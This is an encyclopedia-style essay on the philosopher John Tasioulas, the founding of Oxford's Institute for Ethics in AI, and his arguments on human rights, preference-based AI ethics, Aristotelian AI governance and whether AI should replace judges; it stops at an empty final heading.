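# John Tasioulas and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI

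## Before 2021: a human rights philosopher is chosen to lead a new institute

John Tasioulas (born 1964) is a Greek-Australian moral and legal philosopher who has written mainly on human rights, punishment and international law, and more recently on artificial intelligence. From October 2020 to September 2025 he was the first director of the Institute for Ethics in AI, a research institute in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He resigned five months after the university began investigating allegations of harassment against him, which he denies, according to *Questions about Sexual Harassment at Oxford* (2025), a College Ethics blog post that draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

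### The gift and the objections to it

The Institute exists because Stephen A. Schwarzman, the American co-founder and chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150 million in June 2019. Kirka (2019), in *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies* for the Associated Press, described the money as a gift for an institute on the ethics of AI. The university's plan was broader. Its announcement, University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities*, began with the Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, a building that would bring seven subject areas together for the first time and include a new library and a 500-seat concert hall. The Institute would be housed there and belong to the Faculty of Philosophy. The university called the gift its largest since the Renaissance. As a precedent for placing AI among the humanities,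 it said that the humanities had helped to guide the debate on medical ethics thirty years before.

In September 2019 an open letter charged that the building would rest on "the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people across the world". The student newspaper Cherwell reported 42 signatories, while Yale Daily News counted 94, including 23 faculty members. By November there were more than 100. The critics cited a United Nations special rapporteur who had blamed Blackstone for worsening the housing crisis. They also pointed to Hidrovias, a largely Blackstone-owned company in Brazil that stood to gain from a highway through the Amazon. Cherwell reported that the Oxford branch of the lecturers' union also said the gift went against the university's stated aims on equality and climate change. The letter's signatories wanted the university to publish the details of its checks on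 the donor, and one group among them, Common Ground, wanted it to refuse the money.

A university spokesperson said that Oxford's Committee to Review Donations had approved Schwarzman after weighing ethical, legal, financial and reputational issues, and that no gift may influence academic freedom. The vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, asked whether critics really wanted Oxford to "turn down the biggest gift in modern times" (Cherwell, *‘Oxford Against Schwarzman’ anticipates billionaire’s arrival with new call to action*, 2019). Blackstone called the letter's claims false. Its spokesperson said that Hidrovias had no interest in the road and that Blackstone had created more than 64,000 rental homes since 2012.

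Little of the quarrel concerned AI. The assurance about academic freedom addresses the worry that a donor will steer research, but not the letter's main complaint, which was that Oxford's name would lend respectability to Blackstone's business. That could happen however free the researchers were. In response to the demand for openness, the spokesperson listed the kinds of issue the committee considers but disclosed none of its findings.

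### The first team and its director

Until the university found a director, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt guided the Institute, which was looking for partners in industry and academia. In September 2020 the university named a first team of seven, all philosophers. The University of Oxford's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI* lists Tasioulas as director, Carissa Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown as associate professors, Carina Prunkl and Ted Lechterman as postdoctoral fellows, and two doctoral students. The Institute had not yet published anything when Véliz, whose book on privacy was about to appear, said in a fuller version of the announcement that its research would be "completely independent from the pressures of Big Tech".

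Tasioulas came to the institute from King's College London. According to the University of Oxford's *John Tasioulas*, a profile page that still lists him as director, he took degrees in philosophy and law at Melbourne in 1989, lectured in jurisprudence at Glasgow from 1992 to 1998, and received his Oxford doctorate in 1996. After Glasgow, he taught at Corpus Christi College, Oxford, until 2010, and held a chair of jurisprudence at University College London from 2011 to 2014. According to Schmidt Sciences' *John Tasioulas*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz supervised his doctoral thesis, which was on moral relativism, the view that no moral standard holds for everyone.

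At King's he directed the Yeoh Tiong Lay Centre for Politics, Philosophy and Law, which a £7 million gift from an alumnus's family had made possible. Oxford was therefore hiring someone who had already run a new, donor-funded centre with colleagues from several disciplines. He specialised in human rights, not computing. He told Nigel Warburton in *The best books on Human Rights* that the subject combined his interest in whether morality is objective with an older liking for international law.

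### What human rights are, and what they rest on

Tasioulas defends what philosophers call the orthodox view, that human rights are moral rights all people have simply because they are human, whether or not any law recognises them. On this view, people discover these rights by ordinary moral reasoning, the same kind they use to work out that they should keep promises. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, had dismissed rights without law as nonsense. Tasioulas answers that Bentham believed in a moral principle independent of law, the principle of utility, and so needs a further argument to rule out another such principle that confers rights.

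The rival "political" view, which originated in a few pages of John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999), defines human rights by their political role, above all between states. For Rawls, a state that violates human rights loses its claim to its citizens' obedience and, where the violations are widespread and persistent, its immunity from forcible intervention. Raz and Charles Beitz adopted the idea that human rights license outside intervention or concern, while Ronald Dworkin adopted the link with legitimacy. *Theoretical foundations of human rights*, an outside survey of the debate, places Tasioulas with James Griffin, his former colleague at Corpus Christi, among those who find such definitions reductive. Tasioulas therefore disagreed with Raz, his supervisor, about what human rights are, although he adopted Raz's general theory of rights.

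Rawls wanted a list of human rights that nobody could fairly call a Western imposition, so he kept it short and did not base its justification on contested doctrines about human dignity or the good life. The list includes freedom from slavery but not free speech or the right to work. Tasioulas replies that a claim can be justified even if many people remain unpersuaded. Following Griffin, he also holds that the fact that another society denies a right does not by itself settle what outsiders may do to that society. If he is right, there is much less reason to keep the list short, because recognising a right no longer amounts to threatening anyone. But defenders of the orthodox view must then explain what makes the rights objectively valid, which Rawls had avoided having to do.

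Tasioulas tries to pay it in *On the Foundations of Human Rights* (2015). His argument for any particular right, to some object X, runs as follows:

1. For every human being in a given historical period, having X serves at least one basic interest, such as health, autonomy, friendship, achievement or play.
2. In each person's case, taken singly, that interest matters enough to make a case for placing duties on others.
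3. Those duties are feasible, given human nature and the social conditions of the period.
4. Everyone living in that period therefore has a right to X.

The interests are objective, meaning they are good for people whether or not people want them, and they do not reduce to a single value such as pleasure. One right usually protects several interests. The right not to be tortured, for example, protects health, freedom from pain, and the capacity to make decisions and form close relationships. Griffin had based human rights on personhood alone, meaning the capacity to choose and pursue a conception of the good life. Tasioulas objects that infants and people with advanced dementia lack that capacity but surely have a right not to be tortured.

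Human rights rest on both interests and equal human dignity, a moral status that every human being shares, from newborn babies to scientific geniuses. Dignity explains why nobody may simply add up interests across people. A right to seize organs from healthy people might satisfy more interests overall, but it would treat human beings as mere places where interests are located. For a similar reason, the distress that racists feel at equal treatment doesn't count in deciding whether a right against discrimination exists.

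The hardest steps are 2 and 3, where an interest has to give rise to a duty. Few things matter more to a good life than romantic love, but nobody has a right to it, because love given out of duty is not the love we wanted. Tasioulas admits that philosophers can offer no decisive test for when an interest crosses this threshold, and that moral reasoning may leave the content of a right partly open until law or convention settles it. This weakens his theory, because the threshold is what separates his human rights from a "shopping list" of good things, yet it depends more on case-by-case judgement than any other part.

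### The right to health and its minimum core

Tasioulas and Vayena (2016) apply this method to health in *The place of human rights and the common good in global health policy*. International human rights law recognizes a right to the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health, but they argue that this right, taken literally, cannot exist. Nobody can bring every person up to one very high standard, whatever their genes and history. If the standard is instead the best each individual could reach, meeting it would require constant interference with what people eat, how they work and how they spend their leisure, against their own interest in autonomy. A right to the highest attainable standard of health *care* avoids that problem, but it would be too expensive for those who must pay and too damaging to other rights. They defend a more modest right to medical services and public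 health measures such as clean water and sanitation. Education and housing also improve health, but they fall under separate rights.

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan had raised an objection to this kind of reasoning. Vaccinating a whole population protects everyone, but one person's health could hardly justify the expense and compulsion involved, so it seems that no individual can have a right to herd immunity. Tasioulas and Vayena point out that the same argument would rule out the right not to be tortured, since no single person's safety justifies the cost of police and courts either. They propose weighing the benefit to each person against that person's proportionate share of the cost. This preserves the right to herd immunity, but makes the theory less purely individual than its opening steps suggest, because each person's share depends on how many others benefit.

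Some governments cannot immediately afford even a modest right to health, so international law allows states to fulfil economic and social rights gradually, as resources permit. This invites the complaint that a government may pick whichever obligations suit it. The doctrine of minimum core obligations is meant to prevent that by holding that some obligations under these rights bind every state immediately. Tasioulas wrote two reports on the doctrine for the World Bank, both dated October 2017, one on the general idea and one on health. The World Bank's *Minimum Core Obligations of Socio-Economic Rights* (2018) summarises both. In an interview with the human rights site EachOther, he used food as an example. A state may need years to secure good food for everyone, but perhaps it must prevent hunger now. Rich states, which cannot plead a lack of resources, may have to do more than the core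 immediately.

King's College London's *Minimum Core Obligations* (2018) notes that Tasioulas offered a five-step procedure for identifying core obligations. He declined to supply a list, telling EachOther that he lacked the "god-like knowledge" it would require and that people would end up arguing over its items instead of the idea. His caution is reasonable for a philosopher, but a health minister dividing a budget would still have to do the hardest part, which is deciding what belongs on the list.

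The development economist Sakiko Fukuda-Parr (2018), in *Conceptualizing Minimum Core Beyond Affordable Goods And Services*, also challenged the content of the minimum core. She observed that Tasioulas defines the core by what states must do immediately, but that discussion of it tends towards a package of cheap goods: oral rehydration, childhood vaccines, and medicines on the World Health Organization's essential list. In her view, refusing trade terms that strengthen drug patents should also count as a core obligation, because a government could do it immediately and without large resources. Her criticism applies more to how the core is discussed than to his definition, which could include her proposal. He and Vayena had already written that estimates of what a right to health would cost cannot simply take the prices drug companies charge under their patents as given.

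Tasioulas's theory of punishment reflects the same value pluralism, the belief that there are several basic values that no single scale can measure. He holds that the point of punishment is to communicate censure to the wrongdoer, and that mercy is a value distinct from justice. A judge may therefore have good reason to give a repentant offender a lighter punishment than the offence deserves, although the offender has no right to this leniency.

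### What he said the Institute was for

Before starting work in October 2020, Tasioulas set out his plans in a university interview, *John Tasioulas on Ethics in AI* (Pickles, 2020). He wanted above all to bring "the highest standards of academic rigour" to the subject, and he thought the institute was well placed to do so because it was inside the largest philosophy department in the English-speaking world. Literature, medicine, history, music, law and computer science were to contribute too. He knew from King's that working across disciplines is hard, because scholars from different fields use the same words in different senses and talk past one another.

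Tasioulas also thought the work had to reach people outside universities. He promised events where the public would feel free to argue, and said that research only specialists could follow would fail in its task. He believed that citizens and legislators should make the decisions about AI policy, and that experts could help them deliberate better. He used the pandemic as an example: scientists can predict what a lockdown will do, but science can't determine how much prosperity a society should give up for health.

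Tasioulas took bioethics as his model, though he also called it "a cautionary tale". He said bioethics had outstanding figures who drew on real expertise in moral and political philosophy, whereas much talk about AI ethics recycled the language of corporate governance or consisted of buzzwords. He did not say what had gone wrong in bioethics, but he did say that philosophers had lost influence. They had once played an active part in British government reports on censorship, IVF and gambling, but none had been involved in the recent House of Lords report on AI.

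Without them, he thought, people were tempted to judge AI by existing law. Tasioulas considered law indispensable for regulation but held that "ethics goes deeper than law", since anyone can ask whether a law is acceptable, and living well takes more than following legal rules. He had reasoned the same way about health. He and Vayena noted that writing the right to health into Brazil's constitution appears to have helped wealthier patients, who could afford to sue, take a larger share of a fixed health budget.

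## 2019 to 2024: a humanistic ethics of AI

The humanistic approach began to take shape in 2019, a year before Oxford announced the Institute's first director. Tasioulas, in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the moral questions about these machines under five headings, whose initials spell FIRST:

- Functionality: does the machine serve a worthwhile goal, and does it do so reliably, without waste and without violating moral norms?
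- Inherent significance: does it matter in itself that a machine does the task and not a person?
- Rights and responsibilities: could a machine have moral or legal rights and duties of its own?
- Side-effects: what else follows from its use, such as unemployment or the loss of human skills?
- Threats: what harm could criminals, companies or governments do with it, or could it do by itself?

He wrote most about functionality and inherent significance. How well a machine must perform depends partly on what people would otherwise have. A robot tutor that teaches worse than a good teacher is still valuable to children who have no teacher. He admits that inherent significance is harder to define. An elderly person may be glad of a robot's help in the bath because it spares them embarrassment. But someone who has applied for jobs for months without a human ever reading their applications may feel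 slighted, even if the software judges as well as an average recruiter.

He also separated three levels of regulation: law, social morality, and the standards that individuals and organisations set for themselves. The right answer can differ between levels. For example, there may be strong moral reasons against taking a robot as a sexual partner, but perhaps the law should permit it out of respect for autonomy, while restricting sales and advertising as it does for cigarettes. He already worried that companies' own codes would overshadow democratic law.

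Tasioulas was dissatisfied with existing lists of AI principles. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 said that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". He objected that what most people believe to be good may differ from what is good for them. In his view, an engineer who polled the public to find out what is right would turn ethics into "a branch of the public relations industry".

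The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen had suggested that machines might one day advise people on moral questions, or even decide for them. Tasioulas thought this depended on which moral theory is correct. If morality consists of one general principle and a lot of calculation about consequences, as utilitarians hold, machines could become very good at it. If it takes judgement about particular situations, along with emotions such as guilt and empathy, machines are unlikely to do it well.

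### The case against adding up preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) challenged preference-based utilitarianism, the form of utilitarianism that he thinks dominates AI. It holds that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total satisfaction of people's preferences.

He attributes its hold to the habits of the field. AI researchers work with data and formal methods, and they treat optimisation, the search for the highest-scoring option, as the core of rational thought. A moral theory that collects data on what people want and then maximises the fulfilment of those wants will seem natural to them. His main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose *Human Compatible* (2019) is about the danger that AI will escape human control. Tasioulas reads Russell as assuming that morality means maximising the fulfilment of preferences,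 and complains that Russell asks what people ought to prefer only in the last few pages. He adds that economists and governments use wealth as a measurable substitute for satisfied preferences. GDP then drives decisions about technology, and goods that markets supply badly, such as access to justice, get neglected.

The evidence for this broad claim is thin. It consists of one book and a similarity between a theory and a working method, and Tasioulas himself speaks of a "suspicion". He also says that people who reject utilitarianism may still be influenced by it, which makes the claim hard to test. AI research has provided better support. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's choices between rival answers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024) describe reliance on preferences as the dominant practice in alignment, the effort to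 make AI systems act on human values. Like Tasioulas, they criticise it, partly because a single scale of utility leaves no room for values that cannot be ranked against each other.

Tasioulas's most serious objection is that adding up preferences can justify violating rights. If enough Romans enjoy watching lions eat a few Christians, their combined preferences may outweigh those of the victims. Preferences may also express racism or sexism, rest on false information, or have adapted to oppression. He thinks ethics cannot treat existing wants as the final measure of value, because it includes asking what we should want.

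The largest gap in his argument is that he mentions "patched-up" versions of utilitarianism, which some philosophers defend, but doesn't examine them. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), counted only the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully, and excluded antisocial ones such as sadism and envy. The Roman spectators' pleasure would then not count. Harsanyi's reason was that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, which cannot oblige anybody to help one person hurt another.

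These repairs deal with ignorance and malice, but they do less for people who have learned to expect little, who may know all the facts and still ask for almost nothing. They also leave the problem of rights, because preferences without malice can still outweigh a vital interest. For example, several patients' wish to live could outweigh a healthy person's interest in not having a surgeon seize their organs. And if preferences count only when they show goodwill, they are no longer the ultimate standard, which is much of what Tasioulas wanted to show.

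### Plural values, procedures and participation

His alternative has three elements. The first is value pluralism, which he carries over from his work on human rights and punishment. It leads him to reject any single master concept for AI ethics, even human rights, on which he had made his name. Rights do not cover all of AI's damage to the environment, and mercy matters even though nobody has a right to it. He also argues that a conflict of values does not always have one best answer. His example is the choice of a career. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but no single profession need be best for that person. If so, there may be no best answer for an optimising system to find.

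The second element is procedures. In cancer diagnosis, people mostly want the right answer and hardly care whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. In criminal sentencing, they also care how the court reaches its decision and who answers for it, so something might still be lost if a machine decided the sentence, even if it was less biased.

To illustrate the importance of participation, Tasioulas imagines a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply, so that everyone feels content without having done anything. He holds that well-being consists mainly in succeeding at worthwhile activities. He therefore concludes that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could make up for lost wages but not for the loss of work as an activity, unless art, friendship, play or religion could fill that gap for most people who lose their jobs.

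Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. In one version of that idea, an AI system would collect all citizens' preferences and choose the policy with the most support. In *The classical key to the AI revolution*, an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, he gives three reasons why this would not be democratic. Democracy draws on citizens' considered judgements about the common good, not their preferences. Those judgements should come out of informed debate among equals. Citizens also have to make the decision themselves and answer for it.

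He also applies this demand to the humanities. The 2022 essay grew out of a short piece for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The piece is also available on the Blog of the APA as *The Role of the Arts and Humanities in Thinking about Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he says that humanities research should give ordinary citizens a chance to express their own views. He also admits that philosophy has often encouraged the formal, systematising ethics he attacks.

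### One school place, decided two ways

Suppose a city uses an AI system to allot school places. Hill School and River School each have one place left, and two children, Ada and Ben, need places. The system estimates how much each family wants each school, on a scale of 0 to 100. It puts Ada's parents at 90 for Hill and 40 for River, and Ben's foster carers at 60 and 30. Sending Ada to Hill and Ben to River gives a total of 90 + 30 = 120. The reverse gives 60 + 40 = 100, so the system gives Ada the place at Hill.

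But Ben has a speech disorder, and his carers do not know that only Hill has a therapist. If they knew, they would rate Hill at 95, and the total for sending him there would rise to 135. If thirty families at Hill also disliked having children in care at the school, and each would lose one point if he came, the total would drop to 105 and Ada would win again. Under a repaired theory like Harsanyi's, Ben goes to Hill, because the theory corrects for the carers' ignorance and excludes the families' hostility.

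A pluralist might well choose Ben too, but because he needs to be able to speak, regardless of how strongly anyone wants it for him. Ada may have other kinds of claim, such as a sister at Hill or a long journey to River. If no common scale ranks a sister against a therapist, either placement may be defensible, and it then matters who chooses. On Tasioulas's principles, that should be a person who can give both families reasons they understand and who is accountable for the decision. Parents and other citizens should also have a say in the admission rules.

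A utilitarian can reply that people want to be heard, so a complete calculation would include that preference. But then a hearing is worth only as much as people want it. Ben's carers may have dealt with officials for so long that they no longer care about being heard, but on the humanistic view the city still owes them a hearing.

An engineer building the system could fairly complain that adding up at least provides an instruction, whereas a list of values that no scale can rank does not. Tasioulas partly answered this in 2019 by arguing that engineers need not settle moral philosophy first. People with different theories can agree on some basic standards, which engineers can write into a system as rules or have it learn from experts' past decisions. He also co-wrote *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system that lists the values, rights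 and duties bearing on a situation and judges whether each counts for or against an action. Such a system could point out both Ben's disorder and Ada's sister, but it would not settle which matters more.

Other researchers have tried to go further. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. For the school system, families, teachers and officials would agree on rules for admissions. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite their moral disagreements. Tasioulas replies to this kind of view that the duty to respect disagreement is itself a moral claim, so nobody can avoid taking a stand on what is true in ethics. He is right, but this helps the engineer less than an agreed set of rules would. Pluralism can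 rule out bad ways of deciding, but for the remaining choices it depends on institutions that somebody still has to design.

### How ethics shrank

In October 2023 Tasioulas gave the Elson Ethics Lecture, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tasioulas 2023), at St George's Chapel in Windsor Castle. He said people often met his talks with suspicion because they took "AI ethics" to mean that technology companies would regulate themselves. He blamed the companies, which had published codes of abstract principles and hired in-house ethicists to ward off stricter regulation. Critics who dismiss ethics for this reason, he argued, have accepted the companies' definition of it. His example in the 2022 essay was the scholar Kate Crawford, who urged people to "focus less on ethics and more on power", yet judged power by equality, justice and democracy, which are ethical ideas or need ethical defence.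 Ethics covers personal choices, such as whether to buy a robot companion for one's mother, as well as questions of law, such as whether to ban facial recognition.

Tasioulas also argued in the lecture that algorithmic habits of thought had impoverished ethics. He criticised Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which measures welfare by pleasure or satisfied preferences. He granted that it is attractive because it resembles science, counts everyone equally and leaves less room for biased judgement. But, following James Griffin, he called it a double fantasy to suppose that people can survey all their options and calculate the best, and that they can sacrifice their own interests whenever maximising total welfare requires it.

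Utilitarians usually reply that their theory defines what makes acts right and doesn't require people to calculate all day. The point about calculation is also weaker when applied to machines, which can process far more than a person can. Tasioulas concedes that subtler forms of utilitarianism exist, but objects that powerful figures in AI don't acknowledge how contested the theory is. That objection is easier to defend than the charge that the theory is empty.

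### Aristotle as a guide

Josiah Ober, a Stanford scholar of ancient Greek politics, and Tasioulas gave the fullest version of the alternative in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024). They take from Aristotle the idea that humans are by nature reasoning, social and communicating animals, and that a good life consists in using those capacities well and with others. They also take his idea of practical wisdom, the ability to judge ends as well as means, which no set of rules can replace. On this account, a political community exists to let every member flourish, and its citizens take turns at "ruling and being ruled".

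From this they conclude that AI systems should be "intelligent tools" that extend what people can do. At work, AI should take over dangerous and degrading jobs but should not replace people wholesale, and workers should have a say in how firms use it, as they do on German company boards. Ober and Tasioulas disagree with philosophers who suggest that people without jobs could find achievement in games. They argue that getting a ball into a hole is a trivial goal, while a nurse or a plumber does something that other people need.

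For politics, Ober and Tasioulas look to Athens, where a council of 500 citizens, chosen by lot for a year, set the agenda for an assembly that any citizen could attend. AI could help a modern state do something similar by drawing random panels of citizens, presenting the same information to each person in a form that suits them, and measuring support for rival proposals. However, whoever controlled software that words the facts differently for every voter would have great influence over the vote. Ober and Tasioulas call for human monitors and warn that an elite might capture the system, but they do not say who would choose the monitors.

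On regulation, they advise governments to start from existing law in areas such as intellectual property and the environment. They consider "safety", the theme of the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, too narrow a goal because it leaves out what AI is supposed to be good for. They find the main regulatory models one-sided because China's relies too heavily on the state, America's on the market and the European Union's on rights. International rules, they argue, should cover only what states cannot manage alone. The paper also proposes a qualified human right to have a person make certain decisions, such as those about university admission and priority for medical treatment.

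Aristotle is a contested guide. Liberals in the tradition of John Rawls deny that the state should promote any one view of the good life, and Alasdair MacIntyre, himself an Aristotelian, thought human rights incompatible with Aristotle's ethics. Ober and Tasioulas reject Aristotle's defence of slavery, his views on women and his ranking of contemplation above other lives, and they add democracy, personal freedom and human rights. They say that an ethics of fallible, reasoning beings ought to improve over 2,400 years. That is reasonable, but it means they use modern convictions to choose which parts of Aristotle to keep. They also call his framework the "most compelling" one available after comparing it mainly with utilitarianism, the pursuit of wealth and human rights law. They don't consider Kantian and Confucian ethics as fully. Much of their practical advice doesn't depend on Aristotle,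 since a follower of Rawls could support citizens' panels or a say for workers simply because people are equals.

The white paper defends liberal democracy, but Tasioulas suggests in his Engelsberg Ideas essay that democracy alone could be the basis for cooperation on global rules. That would allow cooperation with Hungary and India despite their illiberal policies.

### General intelligence and the AI of its date

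The 2022 essay ends with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match the full range of human abilities. Tasioulas doubted that AGI would arrive in the foreseeable future and thought that talk of it distracted people from nearer problems. He also rejected the idea of intelligence behind it. Russell counts a machine as intelligent if it is good at achieving its goals, so one that killed everybody to make more paper clips could be superintelligent. Tasioulas replied that real intelligence includes judging whether a goal is worth having. This may be a better use of the word, but it does not reduce the danger, since a machine that is good at achieving its goals could do enormous harm without being able to judge them.

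He did think that imagining AGI could help with the old question of what gives every human being equal worth. The robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* wonders whether a person's special value lies in the love of others. Tasioulas objects that other people's love could hardly confer value unless those people already had it, and that the unloved would then have none. If human dignity depends largely on reason, a reasoning machine might have a claim to dignity too, and people have yet to work out what they owe even to animals. The 2024 paper concludes that nobody should try to build AGI, and that if someone did build it, using it as a tool would repeat Aristotle's mistake about "natural slaves".

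Some of these claims depended on the AI systems of the time. In 2019 Tasioulas put general AI "at best in the very remote future". In 2024 Ober and Tasioulas wrote that GPT-4 and similar models lacked anything approaching common sense, though they did not rule out better systems later. As of late 2026, the 2019 judgement looks much too confident. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and later models are stronger. Their practical judgement has lagged behind their skill at well-defined problems. Tasioulas also denied that such systems understand anything or can choose their own ends, and neither their skill nor their weaker practical judgement settles whether he was right.

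Other parts of his case do not depend on what machines can do. In the Elson Lecture, Tasioulas took up Joseph Weizenbaum's question of which tasks people should keep from machines even if machines could do them. Weizenbaum was the computer scientist who built the early chatbot Eliza. Tasioulas's appeals to the value of meaningful work and self-government are part of this case. In 2019 he had imagined just and benevolent machines, wiser than any human ruler, and argued that government by them would still seriously undermine people's freedom to run their own affairs.

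## 2021 to 2026: algorithms, courts and human rights

Tasioulas's most detailed answer to Weizenbaum's question about which tasks people should keep from machines concerns judging. He presented it in a lecture at the University of Vienna in October 2021 and published it as *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He asks whether AI adjudicative tools, which decide legal cases in place of a judge, could in principle serve the rule of law better than judges do. The rule of law is the ideal that those in power act under law, by methods that the people subject to it can understand and challenge.

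The paper opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors rush from one slave to the next, prescribe by trial and error, and explain nothing. The free doctor questions the patient and his friends, teaches him about his illness, and prescribes only with his consent, so the patient takes part in his own cure rather than, at best, just receiving one. Plato used the comparison to argue that laws should begin with preambles explaining their purpose. Tasioulas applies it to courts, and likens the slave doctor's trial and error to a machine-learning system trained on a vast store of data.

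### The case for AI judges

Tasioulas chooses a "thin" conception of the rule of law that favours machines. It comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller and leaves out democracy and human rights, which some legal theorists include. Laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials should follow them. Tasioulas concentrates on the last requirement, which Fuller called congruence. A machine might meet it well because it does not get tired, take bribes or fear unpopularity.

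Its defenders offer three main arguments. The first is that it would widen access to justice. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, cites an estimate that only 46 per cent of people live under the protection of the law, and India alone has a backlog of some 30 million cases. Cheap, fast decisions would let many people use rights they now have only on paper.

Another argument for algorithms is consistency. In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe how much judges differ when they should agree. In one study of randomly assigned American asylum cases, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Sunstein argues that an algorithm would treat identical cases identically, whatever the day of the week. But all three mostly recommend algorithms as aids, partly because they expect people to resist full replacement.

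The American law professor Eugene Volokh makes the boldest argument, proposing a legal version of the Turing test. If a panel of expert lawyers finds a machine's judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges, he sees no good reason not to let it serve as a judge. Some practising lawyers expect AI judges to be appointed. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, a paper that argues against AI judges, quotes a lawyer who wrote in 2023 that their arrival was "only a matter of time".

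Tasioulas first answers these arguments on their own terms. When he wrote, no system had passed anything like Volokh's test. Litigants might learn to game a machine, and lawyers who no longer decided cases might lose the skill to check its decisions. He also accuses Sunstein of redefining the task to fit what an algorithm can do. Sunstein treats bail as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend, but a judge also considers the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the accused's dependants. Where such values conflict, several decisions may be equally reasonable, so some of what looks like noise may not be error.

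Sunstein's claim about consistency also fits some systems better than others. Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently. But engineers can reduce that variation, along with many of the faults Tasioulas lists. In his 2023 Elson Lecture, Tasioulas admitted that objections of this kind may seem short-sighted, then asked what would remain if engineers overcame them.

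### What a perfect sentence would still lack

Tasioulas thinks Volokh is plainly wrong to hold that "what matters is the result, not the process". Someone choosing a life partner has reason to choose well, but also to choose for themselves, even if a wise parent would choose better. Tasioulas therefore separates output values, which concern whether a decision is correct, from process values, which concern how someone reaches it and who answers for it.

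He treats process values as part of the rule of law. In his view, the main point of clear, public and stable laws is to respect people's rational autonomy, meaning their ability to step back from their inclinations, weigh the reasons for an action and follow their own judgement. He asks whether a decision-maker that lacks this ability can fully respect it in others.

Suppose a court must sentence Leo for a burglary, and the law allows between six and eighteen months in prison. The court uses a tool that is as accurate and consistent as the best judges. It gives Leo ten months, the sentence those judges would have given him.

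Leo can still ask why he got ten months and not six. The value at stake is explainability, and Tasioulas identifies four ways a system might fail to provide it. There may be no explanation, because even the engineers cannot trace how the system reached its answer. Leo may be unable to understand the explanation. The explanation may describe a statistical pattern without justifying the sentence. Or the system may offer a good legal justification that played no part in producing the result. Researchers found that one system trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. If Leo's tool similarly relied on his postcode but cited the seriousness of burglary, his lawyer could rebut that justification without addressing the real cause of the sentence.

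A better machine could supply much of what is missing. Language models can already write legal reasons in plain English, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Tasioulas allows that older expert systems, which apply rules written in ordinary language, might avoid this problem. Human judges also sometimes rationalise their decisions, as he acknowledges, so a machine that actually decided by the reasons it gave could do better than some of them.

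Answerability is harder to build into an algorithm. A human judge commits herself to upholding the law and to her sentence as what the law requires, and she then has to answer for it. Tasioulas thinks this has value even to people who lose, and that it partly explains why litigants with poor prospects still want their day in court. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reported that offenders she had worked with wanted a human judge even though they knew a human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm. Her report is limited evidence, and on Tasioulas's own theory of ethics a preference alone cannot show that something is valuable. He treats the offenders' preference as a clue to a value that he then has to argue for separately.

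Defenders of AI judges can reply that people remain responsible, because officials chose the tool and engineers designed it. Tasioulas agrees, but says that these people answer for the system and not for Leo's ten months. Greater accuracy would not close this gap in responsibility. The machine would need to be able to consider whether to commit itself to the law, and Tasioulas denies that current systems, or the kind of AGI that Stuart Russell describes, can do this. A machine with that ability would hardly be a tool, and the warning that Ober and Tasioulas drew from Aristotle's "natural slaves" would seem to apply to using it in a court.

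The last process value is reciprocity. Citizens use their reason to guide their conduct by the law, and officials use theirs to apply the same law. At a trial, each side argues its case, and the judge must consider and answer the arguments. Juries widen this relationship by giving ordinary citizens a part in judging. In the Elson Lecture, Tasioulas called the value "solidarity" and connected it with mercy. A judge who takes four months off Leo's sentence because of his abusive childhood can do so thinking that she might have ended up in his place. A tool could make the same reduction, but it would not express fellow feeling.

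A better machine could help least here. It might one day reason as people do, but it would still have had no childhood and would not be Leo's fellow citizen. This value is also the hardest to weigh, because Leo serves six months either way.

### How strong the conclusion is

Tasioulas says that the process values "do not by themselves warrant the conclusion" that AI tools can never properly replace judges in any context. Any loss of those values has to be weighed against possible gains in accuracy, consistency and speed. He expects the balance to vary with the area of law, the resources available and the values at stake, and he thinks arrangements that combine judges with machines are worth exploring.

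This makes the argument easier to accept but less useful for deciding cases. If Leo would otherwise wait a year in custody for a judge, he might reasonably give up a human hearing to avoid the delay. Tasioulas gives no method for weighing the loss of a hearing against the year in custody, so a minister could agree with the whole paper and still install the tool.

He also considers the complaint that he compares machines with ideal judges, not real ones. He answers that people can at least hope for a human judge who explains the decision, answers for it and shares in it, but nobody can sensibly hope for this from a machine. That is a good reason to improve courts, but it is less help to a defendant whose overworked judge writes two lines of standard wording.

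### Justice Stern's commentary

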